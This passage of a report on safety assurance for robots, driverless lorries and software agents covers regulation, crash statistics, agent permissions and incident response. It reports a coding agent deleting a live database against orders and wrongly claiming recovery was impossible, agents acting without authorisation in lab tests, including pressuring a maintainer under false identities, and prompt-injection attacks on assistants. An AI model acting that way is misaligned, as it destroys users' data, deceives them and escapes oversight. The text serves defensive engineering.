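| Trustworthy | The company itself | Who can ground the fleet, and have they ever done so? |

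Aurora's public framework is well structured and covers far more than driving skill. But it consists mostly of claims Aurora thinks it has to prove, without the test logs and analyses an outsider would need to judge whether it has proved them.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case for that route complete. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety. A company can thus complete its own safety case and still fail to convince a partner that shares the consequences.

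### What a regulator examines

No US federal agency approves a driverless truck before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate crashes and order recalls afterwards. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires commercial driverless vehicles to have state authorisation, although the state relies heavily on the company's own statements.

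European authorities approve vehicle types in advance. EU rules from 2022 let them approve some fully automated vehicles, including goods vehicles that run between fixed hubs. A UN working party has drafted a global regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. It would bind only the countries that apply it. The US belongs to a parallel agreement, under which it would still have to make its own rule.

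The UN draft sets out four kinds of evidence. The authority assesses the manufacturer's **safety case** and audits its **safety management system**, which covers how the company finds hazards, assigns responsibility and responds to problems. It then has the vehicle **tested** on tracks and real roads. After approval, the manufacturer must **monitor the vehicles in use** and report serious events.

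The safety case, track tests, company audit and field monitoring each make up for a weakness in the others. An authority that runs 50 track tests without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above about 6%, so it should use the tests mainly to check particular claims in the safety case. The audit matters because a company can operate a good vehicle carelessly. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's supervisors rarely checked the camera pointing at their drivers, which track testing would not have revealed. Field monitoring can find hazards that nobody listed, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

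### Miles and crashes

Operators often cite the distance their vehicles have covered without a serious crash. The best-known comparison is of driverless taxis with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at the taxi company Waymo, compared the crash record of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

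The study avoids several common mistakes by counting crashes regardless of fault, comparing the taxis with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas, and adjusting for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. It provides good evidence that Waymo's taxis injured fewer people on those streets than human drivers would have. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and there were too few very serious crashes to provide much evidence about deaths. The study also provides almost no evidence about how safe a driverless 36-tonne lorry would be on a motorway at night.

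There is far less data on driverless trucks. By October 2025 Aurora reported more than 100,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 miles without such a collision are compatible with a rate of up to 30 per million miles, 20 times the very roughly 1.5 large-truck crashes per million miles that US police record. Even a million such miles would leave the upper bound at twice the police-recorded rate. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the police records include crashes that were someone else's fault.

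The rate of fatal crashes takes much longer to measure. Large trucks in the US are involved in about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, an operator would need about 170 million miles without a fatal crash. Fifty trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year would take 17 years, and the software would change many times before then. A clean record over a few hundred thousand miles therefore justifies only continuing a cautious trial.

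### Three levels of proof

| | Warehouse robot | Pavement robot or drone | Driverless lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Usually the manufacturer, then the employer for its own site | State or local authorities for the robot, the FAA for the drone | A type-approval authority in Europe, some US states, but no US federal agency in advance |
| What evidence | Risk assessment, level d detection and braking, tests on site | Limits on weight, speed and place, plus proof of the protections for each drone operation | Safety case, audit of the company, track and road tests, reports from use |
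| Who watches | One supervisor for many robots | Remote staff, who can't prevent a sudden collision | Remote staff, who can advise but react too slowly to steer |
| What happens on failure | It brakes and stands still, away from exits | The robot stops clear of the road, and the drone lands somewhere prepared or opens a parachute | It leaves the traffic and stops on the shoulder or at an exit |

The evidence in the table increases with the possible harm, but approval requirements don't always. In the US, a company needs federal permission to fly a small parcel by drone over a field beyond the pilot's sight, but not to run a driverless lorry on an interstate. This difference comes from the history of aviation and road law and has little to do with risk. A retailer that hires driverless lorries can partly correct for it by requiring in the contract that an independent assessor accept the safety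 case.

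## Software agents

ISO 3691-4 applies to warehouse robots and ISO 13482 to home robots, but there is no settled product standard for the dental booking service's agent. Standards for machines depend on quantities that stay much the same after the machines leave the factory, such as weight, top speed and stopping distance. A software agent has few of these, because the company that uses it chooses its tools and permissions, and the supplier can replace its model overnight. There is also no equivalent of a force limit for lost or leaked data.

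### What companies can follow instead

In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and research on security and identity. The programme aims to get companies to adopt agents as well as to make them safer. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) calls the planned output "voluntary guidelines".

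NIST is also working on agent identity, or how a computer system identifies which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which was already open for comment when the programme began, includes basic questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the project may build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one online service act for a user on another.

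The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped to shape ten principles. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published them with three co-authors on NIST's blog on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, people should become involved as the stakes rise, and a record that the agent can't alter should show what it did. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples. (US practices for handling incidents also date from October.)

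Singapore's guidance is more detailed. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the original version in January. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises companies to limit an agent's access before using it, name the people who answer for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. Its many case studies are useful as worked examples but weak as evidence, because several describe products that the companies featured sell. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

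On 1 May, six cyber security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). Its main advice, as quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is also only guidance, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to expect growing demands for compliance and to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

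Companies can already obtain certificates, but these prove less than a buyer might hope. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the dental company has a process for handling risks, not that its agent can't delete the database. AIUC-1, a private standard from 2025, covers agents themselves, including their security, reliability and privacy. The start-up behind it also works with insurers. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to want strict tests, but a start-up also earns more when more companies pass.

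General law does bind the dental company. British and European data protection law requires it to protect patients' records with security that suits the risk, and it usually has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. It also can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot.

### Two losses in ordinary use

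In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

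The immediate cause was a destructive command that the agent ran against an explicit instruction. The agent was developing the application on the live application's database, with no separate development database, so only the instruction protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

PocketOS, the company in the incident that Ji and colleagues describe, had a separate staging environment, but its agent could reach the live database and the backups. The company needed backups that the agent couldn't reach and credentials that worked only in staging.

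Two cases can't show how often such losses happen. Companies have little reason to publicise their own, so the public record probably leaves most of them out.

### The controls an assessor looks for

Many companies let an agent log in as the person who set it up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability. If an engineer's agent deletes a table, her name appears in the record just as it would if she had deleted it herself. An agent with a *separate identity* has its own name and credentials, linked to a person who is responsible for it. IMDA also wants companies to keep a central register of their agents, so that they can find and remove those they no longer need. An assessor can test whether an agent's identity is separate by switching it off. The agent should lose all its access, and nothing else should stop working.

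*Least privilege* means that the agent can do only what its current job needs. To diagnose a fault, the dental agent has to read error logs but not patients' names. The access system compares each request with a list of permitted actions, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. The tests should include indirect requests. The consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at CDL, a Singaporean property developer, by logging in to accounts with restricted access and gradually steering each conversation towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The assessor should therefore check for credentials in the files the agent can read.

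An ordinary API key, a kind of password one program uses to call another, works for anyone who holds it and may last for years. People often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. With *short-lived credentials*, a separate service checks the dental agent's identity when it starts a job and issues a token that works for, say, 15 minutes on one database. Somebody who finds the token in a log a week later can't use it. A stronger version also makes the agent prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Expiry does little to protect the company from its own agent, which can delete a database in seconds.

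*Staging* protects users only if the test copy of the service has its own database and credentials, and no connection to the live service. The company should release exactly the version that passed its tests there, because any later change creates an untested version. Some faults will still get through, because a copy with invented patients won't reproduce four hundred practices opening at eight on a Monday morning.

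*Spending limits* cap how much an agent can use. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and separate secure hardware blocks anything outside the permitted limits. A cap on single payments would be weaker, because an agent that can pay £100 at a time can lose £100,000 in a thousand payments.

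The dental company can apply the same idea to data. If the database lets the agent delete at most 50 records an hour, erasing all two million patients' records would take more than four years. An engineer would have to lift the limit when a large deletion is needed, which provides a good chance to review the agent's plan first.

*Rollback*, or returning to an earlier version, is dependable only if the company has practised it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital describes what can happen otherwise. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders to the stock market. To fix this, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then sent unintended orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. No AI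 was involved, but an agent could make the same mistake faster.

Restoring the code doesn't restore the data, either. Suppose the dental service backs up its database at 2 a.m. and the agent destroys it at 5 p.m. If each practice has taken 40 bookings that day, the restored copy will lack 16,000 appointments. The assessor should ask to see a full restore, with a record of how long it took and what was missing.

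Finally, the agent needs *logs it can't alter*. The software around the agent should record the actual commands and store them under an account that can add entries but can't edit or delete them. The agent's own report isn't a substitute, as Lemkin found when his told him that the data was gone for good. To reveal tampering, the logging system can give each entry a fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

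H is a function whose result changes completely if a single character of its input changes. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to a system that the agent can't reach.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a patient types a note into the booking form and the form crashes. The dental agent reads the error report, which includes the note, and the note contains an instruction to send a copy of the appointments table to an outside address. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text and has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should obey, so the agent may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or *indirect* prompt injection when the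 instruction comes from something the agent reads rather than from its user.

A hazard analysis can easily miss this because nothing has broken. The agent understood an instruction, followed it correctly and used access it legitimately had. A test of how well it follows instructions might count the run as a success. But the person who wrote the note had no right to give the instruction, and the patients have lost their privacy. The team should record the hazardous scenario as the agent's decision to act on an instruction it reads in text from outside the company. An entry that reads only "a hacker attacks the service" omits that decision, which is the part the team can change.

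Google and several Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that checks the safety of other companies' chatbots. A malicious chatbot could put instructions in its replies, and when the testers tried this, the agent sometimes went to the web addresses it was given. AI office assistants have had similar weaknesses. In June 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have allowed an incoming email to make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

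Filters that look for suspicious text are useful but hard to rely on, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A real attacker would probably need fewer attempts, since they can learn from each failure what to change.

Removing something the attack needs is safer. An agent can leak data if it has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The dental company can't control what patients type, but it can keep patients' records away from the agent that reads error reports, and let that agent connect only to a short list of addresses.

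Those measures wouldn't stop an injected instruction to delete something, so the agent also needs limits on deletion. People could also check outside text before the agent reads it, as the company Stability Solutions does for messages to an agent that answers questions about its products. That may be practical for one demonstration agent, but hardly for error reports from four hundred practices.

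### The dental agent at three permission levels

A company can give an agent its permissions in stages. Dayos, which sells workplace automation, sorted its own IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include releases to the live service. IMDA's account of the scheme gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the sorting prevented any harm.

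The dental company could use three levels. The entries below are judgements about what would be enough at each.

| | Suggest changes | Merge to staging | Deploy to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Read the code and error logs without patients' details, and write proposals | Also change the staging copy without asking | Also release new versions to the practices |
| Worst plausible harm | An engineer accepts a bad change after a quick look | A hidden fault goes out with the next release | Every practice loses its bookings, or records leak |
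| Tests | Fifty past faults with known fixes, and error logs that contain planted instructions | The same, plus attempts to reach the live service from staging | The same, plus attacks on every limit, rollback drills and deliberately faulty releases |
| Oversight | An engineer reads and merges each change | An engineer approves each release after reading all the changes in it | Automatic pauses between release stages, an on-call engineer, and a person's approval for anything irreversible |
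| Evidence | A list of permissions, the test results and a one-page safety case | A safety case that someone outside the team has reviewed, with proof that staging is isolated | A full safety case that an outside assessor has accepted |

An agent that only suggests code changes is close to harmless as long as an engineer reads them. The company can check that the engineer does so by occasionally planting a fault in a suggested change. It should also confirm that the agent can't merge its own work and that the code the agent reads contains no passwords.

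Letting the agent merge to staging only postpones the engineer's review. If the agent merges 30 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read, the engineer needs five hours to read them all. A company that can't spare that time will release code that nobody has read, and the agent will in effect be deploying to production with only staging-level checks. Limiting the agent to 12 merges a day would cut the reading to two hours. The reviews also produce useful evidence. If engineers find no serious fault in 300 varied merges, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of merges contain one they would recognise.

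That figure doesn't measure how the agent will use its access to the live service, so deployment needs its own evidence. Suppose the agent makes 500 releases a year, 1% of them are faulty, and monitoring at the first five practices catches 90% of the faults before the release goes any further. Five faulty releases a year will reach those five practices, and about one every two years will reach all four hundred. The company might accept that if the result is an afternoon without online booking, but not if patients' records are permanently lost, so permission to release new versions must not include the power to delete the database or its backups. The pause before the wider release also has to be long enough for faults to appear, since an hour's wait won't reveal a fault in reminders that go out the evening before an appointment.

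Approvals also need limits. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, lets a user's permission to edit files expire at the end of the session. It can also ask again when a command resembles one the user already approved but includes a suspicious addition. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the approval system fails. For the dental agent, a release at three in the morning would therefore wait if the on-call engineer didn't answer.

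GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, expanded its use of coding agents gradually. From October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Before it began extending the agents to other agencies, it set up central logging and a controlled way to connect outside tools. The dental company should likewise put the controls for the next level in place before it grants the next permission.

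### Is trial and error good enough?

Many software engineers would find all this too cautious. Software is easier to repair than a crashed lorry, since a team can often restore an earlier version within minutes. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on surveys of software teams, reports that teams that release more often also tend to have fewer failed changes and to recover faster. Waiting also carries risks. If a security fix spends two weeks with an assessor, patients' records stay exposed during that time. On this view, a company learns more from making many small mistakes that it can undo than from a long argument about what might go wrong.

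This argument is persuasive for faults that stay inside a system the company can restore. But the finding in *Accelerate* is a correlation, and teams that release often usually have good automatic tests and well-practised rollback, so an agent without them wouldn't become safer by releasing more often.

Faulty software can also spread faster than anyone can withdraw it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike reversed a faulty update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. No AI agent caused this, but any agent that can release software to many customers at once could cause a similar failure.

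Harm to outsiders is the hardest to undo. The PocketOS deletion disrupted car-rental businesses that had no say in what the agent could access. In 2026 several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation during tests. A company can't roll back its agent's changes to somebody else's computers, and may not know what they were.

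Trial and error is therefore reasonable when the company has shown that it can restore the earlier state, the effects can't leave its own systems, and someone will notice the mistake while a good backup still exists. A new layout for the booking page meets these conditions, but a change to the reminder messages doesn't. If the agent texts the wrong time to 16,000 patients on a Thursday evening, an engineer can correct the database in a minute, but many will still miss their appointments on Friday. The company should send the new messages to a few staff phones and have someone read them before sending any to patients.

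## Keeping the assurance valid after release

The warehouse robot's safety case describes two halls, one version of the software and a certain amount of foot traffic. All three can change within a year, while the document stays as the reviewer accepted it. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, points out that a British defence standard defines a safety case for "a given operating environment". He asks whether that definition still works for machines whose surroundings keep changing and are not fully defined.

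### How a good case goes out of date

The agent may change, for example when a supplier installs new navigation software or a mechanic fits a different make of brake pad. The site may change, for example when the warehouse gets a third hall or a smoother floor. People also find uses that nobody analysed. Packers might stand on a parked robot to reach a high shelf, and the dental company's managers might ask the agent for a list of patients who owe money. Sometimes nothing has changed and the safety case was wrong from the start, which the team discovers only when it compares the case's assumptions with records from use.

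Changes can also interact. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026) warns that complex systems behave in ways nobody can explain by examining their components individually. A new floor and new software might each pass their own tests but still cause problems together.

### Measures that can reopen a claim

A **safety performance indicator** is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has to re-examine the claim before relying on it again. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires these indicators because data from use can show that protections that looked adequate at the design stage are inadequate. The number of shelves a robot moves per hour is not a safety performance indicator, because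 no safety claim depends on it.

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends that an indicator have a causal link with the risk, and suggests attaching a specific action to it. Deciding on the action beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad number. These examples are judgements:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rarely step in front of a warehouse robot | Times a week that the fleet brakes for a person | 16 | Slow the robots near the packing stations and reopen the claim |
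| The home robot leaves the evening tablets within the woman's reach | The carer's daily check | One failure | Stop the robot from handling small objects |
| The dental company can restore its database in two hours | A monthly practice restore | One that takes longer | Suspend the agent's permission to change the database |
| The dental agent accepts a refusal | Attempts to get round one | One attempt | Let the agent only suggest changes |

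The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes in *Safety Performance Indicators* that indicators don't improve safety directly, and that irrelevant ones draw attention away from real risks. It adds that small companies may need very few, if any. The agent that renames photo files needs none, because its owner will notice a wrong name and can restore the originals.

### Counting near-misses in the warehouse

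The warehouse case assumed that people step in front of a given robot no more than once in a thousand hours. Suppose the company has fifty robots, each working 20 hours a day, for a total of 7,000 hours a week. If the assumption is true, the fleet should brake for a person no more than about seven times a week. The team counts every such stop, even a gentle one, as a near-miss.

The count will vary from week to week even if nothing has changed. If near-misses happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a week, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k in one week:

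P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 7, adding up the probabilities gives:

| Near-misses in a week | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 13 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 0.24% |

Ten near-misses would therefore be unremarkable. With weekly checks, a threshold of 13 would cause more than one false alarm a year, and a threshold of 16 about one every eight years. But the higher threshold would take longer to reveal a real problem. If the true rate doubled to 14 a week, the count would reach 16 in only about one week in three. It makes sense for someone to watch the video whenever the count reaches 13, and to reopen the claim at 16.

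Suppose the fleet has 16 near-misses this week. Chance is a poor explanation for that many, so the claim no longer holds. The best estimate of the rate is 16 in 7,000 hours, or 2.3 per thousand hours. The staged tests support only a limit of one failure per thousand encounters, so a robot could fail dangerously as often as once every 440,000 hours, rather than once every million.

The company can restore the claim by changing the routes until people step out less often, or by showing that the robots fail in no more than about one in 2,300 encounters. Showing this would take roughly 6,900 staged encounters without a failure, of which it already has 3,000. Waiting for injuries would reveal the problem much more slowly, because even at the higher rate the fleet would have a dangerous failure only about once every 14 months.

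The Poisson check can mislead when stops aren't independent. For example, one party of visitors could cause nine in an afternoon. More seriously, the scanner that stops the robot also creates the record, so if it misses a person altogether, the near-miss isn't logged. The team needs a second source, such as a sample of video or reports from packers. A sudden fall in the count also deserves attention. If the fleet usually has seven near-misses a week, the probability of a week with none by chance is about one in 1,100, so a broken log is more likely.

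### Deciding what a change requires

The team can follow each change through the safety case and mark every claim, assumption and piece of evidence it could affect, instead of retesting everything. Full retesting after every change would make people avoid useful changes, including safety fixes.

| What the change affects | What the team does | Warehouse robot | Dental agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the case | Records the change and the reason | An identical replacement wheel | A new colour on the booking page |
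| Some of the evidence, but not the argument | Repeats the affected tests | A new floor coating, which affects braking | A new version of the database software |
| The operating domain, the hazards or the argument | Looks for hazards again and revises the case | Opening a hall to untrained visitors | Permission to send messages to patients |

A change can belong further down the table than it seems to. The person who proposes it usually wants it to go ahead, so someone else should check the classification when the possible harm is large. The photo agent's owner can both propose a change and check its classification.

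Small changes also add up. The warehouse robot can stop with at least 0.4 metres to spare after its scanner detects a person. Five changes that each add 0.1 metres to the stopping distance would use up that margin, even though each looked too small to matter. After every change, the team should compare the robot with the one described in the original safety case instead of with the previous version, and it should review the whole case at fixed intervals.

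Urgent security fixes can't always wait for tests. The dental company could release such a fix to five practices, run the affected tests the same day, and withdraw the fix if the tests fail.

### When a supplier replaces the model

A new language model is the hardest change to classify, because the company can't inspect what is different. The agent may have the same name, tools and instructions and yet choose different commands. Some of the old evidence survives:

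| Evidence collected with the old model | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| The backup account's password is nowhere that the agent can read | Yes, because it doesn't depend on the model |
| 3,000 attempts to delete records without a backup all failed | Partly, because a more capable model may try something new |
| Engineers caught most planted faults | Partly, because the new model may describe a bad command more persuasively |
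| The agent asked for clarification when an instruction was vague | No |

A supplier's report that its new model is safer on every published test is a good reason to try the model, but the company should also compare its failures with the old model's, job by job. An average can improve while the failures that matter get worse. Suppose the old model fails 20 of the company's 1,000 private test jobs and the new one fails 10. If the old model did eight of those ten correctly, the company has eight new failures to understand, and one of them might be a deletion on the live service.

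It is reasonable to keep using a fixed version of the model until the new one has passed its tests. The new model can first work alongside the old one on real requests, with its commands recorded but not run. It then starts with permission only to suggest changes, and gains each further permission when it passes the tests for it. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model. To detect unannounced changes, the company can run the same hundred jobs every night and investigate if the results shift.

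Retesting every new model can become impractical. If a supplier releases four models a year and a full retest takes six weeks, the company will spend 24 weeks a year retesting. Skipping releases reduces this work, but suppliers eventually withdraw old models. If limits outside the model prevent the severe harm, replacing the model requires only new attacks on those limits, not a new safety argument.

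With the photo agent, the owner can repeat the original afternoon of tests and carry on.

### Daily duties of a company that uses mobile robots

A mobile robot's manufacturer can't see whether the warehouse using it keeps its floor dry. On 23 April 2026, the US robotics industry association A3 (2026) published ANSI/A3 R15.08 Part 3, which covers the user's side of safe use, risk assessment and the management of change over the machinery's whole life. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) announced the standard on 30 September. A3 has a matching Part 3 for fixed industrial robots. Robotics and Automation News (2026) explains that A3 developed the fixed-robot standard in the US because ISO's standards don't cover users' duties in detail, and that risk often comes from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot.

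Under Part 1 of the mobile-robot series, ANSI explains, the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment". Part 3 requires users to manage changes to the "current operating environment", as ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) describes it. The user's central task is to notice when the current environment no longer matches the specified one. For the warehouse, a sensible routine would be:

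- Before each shift, someone cleans the scanners, looks for spills, checks the gate to the loading bay and makes one robot stop for a dummy.
- New and temporary staff have training before they enter the halls.
- A supervisor records every near-miss and every repair.
- A named person approves changes to the layout, the shelves or the working hours, and can keep the robots parked.

A light robot that carries letters around an office needs only an occasional check of its bumper and route. The home robot can do more harm, but the woman can't carry out a shift inspection, so the manufacturer has to build the checks into the robot. The robot could test its own brakes each morning and stay switched off if they fail.

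### Ten practices for agent incidents

Software agents have no equivalent of Part 3, but the US government has published advice on what to do when an agent oversteps its task. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026.

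The agencies define an **SI control incident** as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An **SI control near-miss** is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

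Under this definition, an event can be an incident even if it has no victim. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July in which the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't predict how often products on sale act without authorisation.

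The definition also leaves out much of what a company needs to record. If an attacker uses a patient's note to trick the dental agent into leaking data, the instruction came from the attacker, so the leak isn't a control incident. A collision caused by worn brakes isn't one either. A company should keep one log for all unsafe events, with control incidents as one category.

The ten practices fall into five stages. National Law Review summarises the later ones in detail.

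- **Prepare.** Practice 1 covers technical controls, such as minimal access, short lists of permitted network addresses and a way to stop the agent quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Practice 2 covers people, including drills, severity scores, outside auditors and a channel through which outsiders can report a problem.
- **Detect.** Under practice 3, the operator defines each agent's boundary and watches for unexpected activity. It can plant "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate job would use, so that any attempt to use it reveals an agent out of bounds. Practice 4 protects the monitors. Agents must not be able to reach them or their logs, and the operator should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.
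- **Respond.** Practice 5 covers evidence, including the model, its environment, and logs of refused actions as well as completed ones. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them. Under practice 6, the operator shuts down the affected runs, pauses similar agents, cancels any credentials the agent reached and removes hidden ways back in.
- **Recover.** Practice 7 requires the operator to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.
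- **Report.** The operator informs affected parties (practice 8), notifies government (practice 9) and shares information with the public where appropriate (practice 10).

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that they are particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A dental company would have to adapt them:

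| Stage | Photo-renaming agent | Dental agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Keep the originals on a separate disk | Score severity in advance and practise a shutdown at night |
| Detect | Glance at the folder afterwards | Plant canaries and alert someone if the monitor stops |
| Respond | Close the program | Stop automatically, keep the evidence and cancel credentials |
| Recover | Restore the files and try a copied folder | Repeat the incident in a sandbox before restarting |
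| Report | Tell anyone whose photos were affected | Tell the practices, the regulator and the model's supplier |

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the NIST document isn't written for the organisations an agent harms. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point is a good one. Practice 8 tells the operator to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target. This doesn't help a company recognise an unfamiliar agent on its own servers before a notice arrives, and because the practice is voluntary, it gives the company no right to a notice. The dental practices can secure that right by putting a deadline in their contract, but this option isn't available to a company that has no contract.

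MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering adding a part to its main incident guidance to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This addition would suit companies that use agents but don't build them.

### When to stop and what to show before restarting

The Vanguard USA lists unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that are down or have been tampered with as reasons to apply a shutdown policy. A high-harm agent should therefore stop when its monitor fails, even if it seems to be behaving well, and when a limit fails without causing harm. If the dental agent reaches the backup store but does nothing there, the argument that two million patients' records are protected has still failed. MeriTalk reports that NIST workshop participants warned that agent failures may happen too fast for human responders, so the stop has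 to be automatic wherever harm can happen in seconds.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to decide before an incident what they can isolate without breaking the live service, and what could happen if they do nothing. The dental company might cancel the agent's credentials at once but leave the booking service running. When only one claim is in doubt, restricting the agent may be enough. After the 16 near-misses, the warehouse company could keep its robots working, but more slowly and away from the packing stations. If a robot had failed to stop for someone, the warehouse company should park every robot with the same software until it knew why.

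Before restarting a high-harm agent, the company should be able to show that:

1. it knows what happened, from records that the agent couldn't alter
2. it has rebuilt the system from a version it trusts and closed the weakness
3. the monitors, logs, limits and stop mechanism all work
4. the new controls would have caught the incident
5. somebody with the authority to refuse has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

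These conditions largely follow practice 7. The agencies suggest replaying the incident as one way to meet the fourth condition. A single safe replay proves little, because the agent's choices vary and the next incident won't be identical. If 300 varied versions of the incident all ended safely, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate of no more than about 1%. Retraining a model after an incident can also teach it to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it, so the agencies advise against recovery methods that would make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

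For a low-harm agent, undoing the damage and finding the cause is enough, and the owner can decide alone.

### Who has to be told

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuous sharing of safety information. Most legal duties to report depend on the harm and the product, and apply whether or not an AI system made the decision:

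| Situation | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A machine kills a worker in the US | The employer | 8 hours |
| A worker in the US needs admission to hospital or loses a limb or an eye | The employer | 24 hours |
| A machine causes a serious listed injury at work in Britain | The employer | Notice without delay, full report within 10 days |
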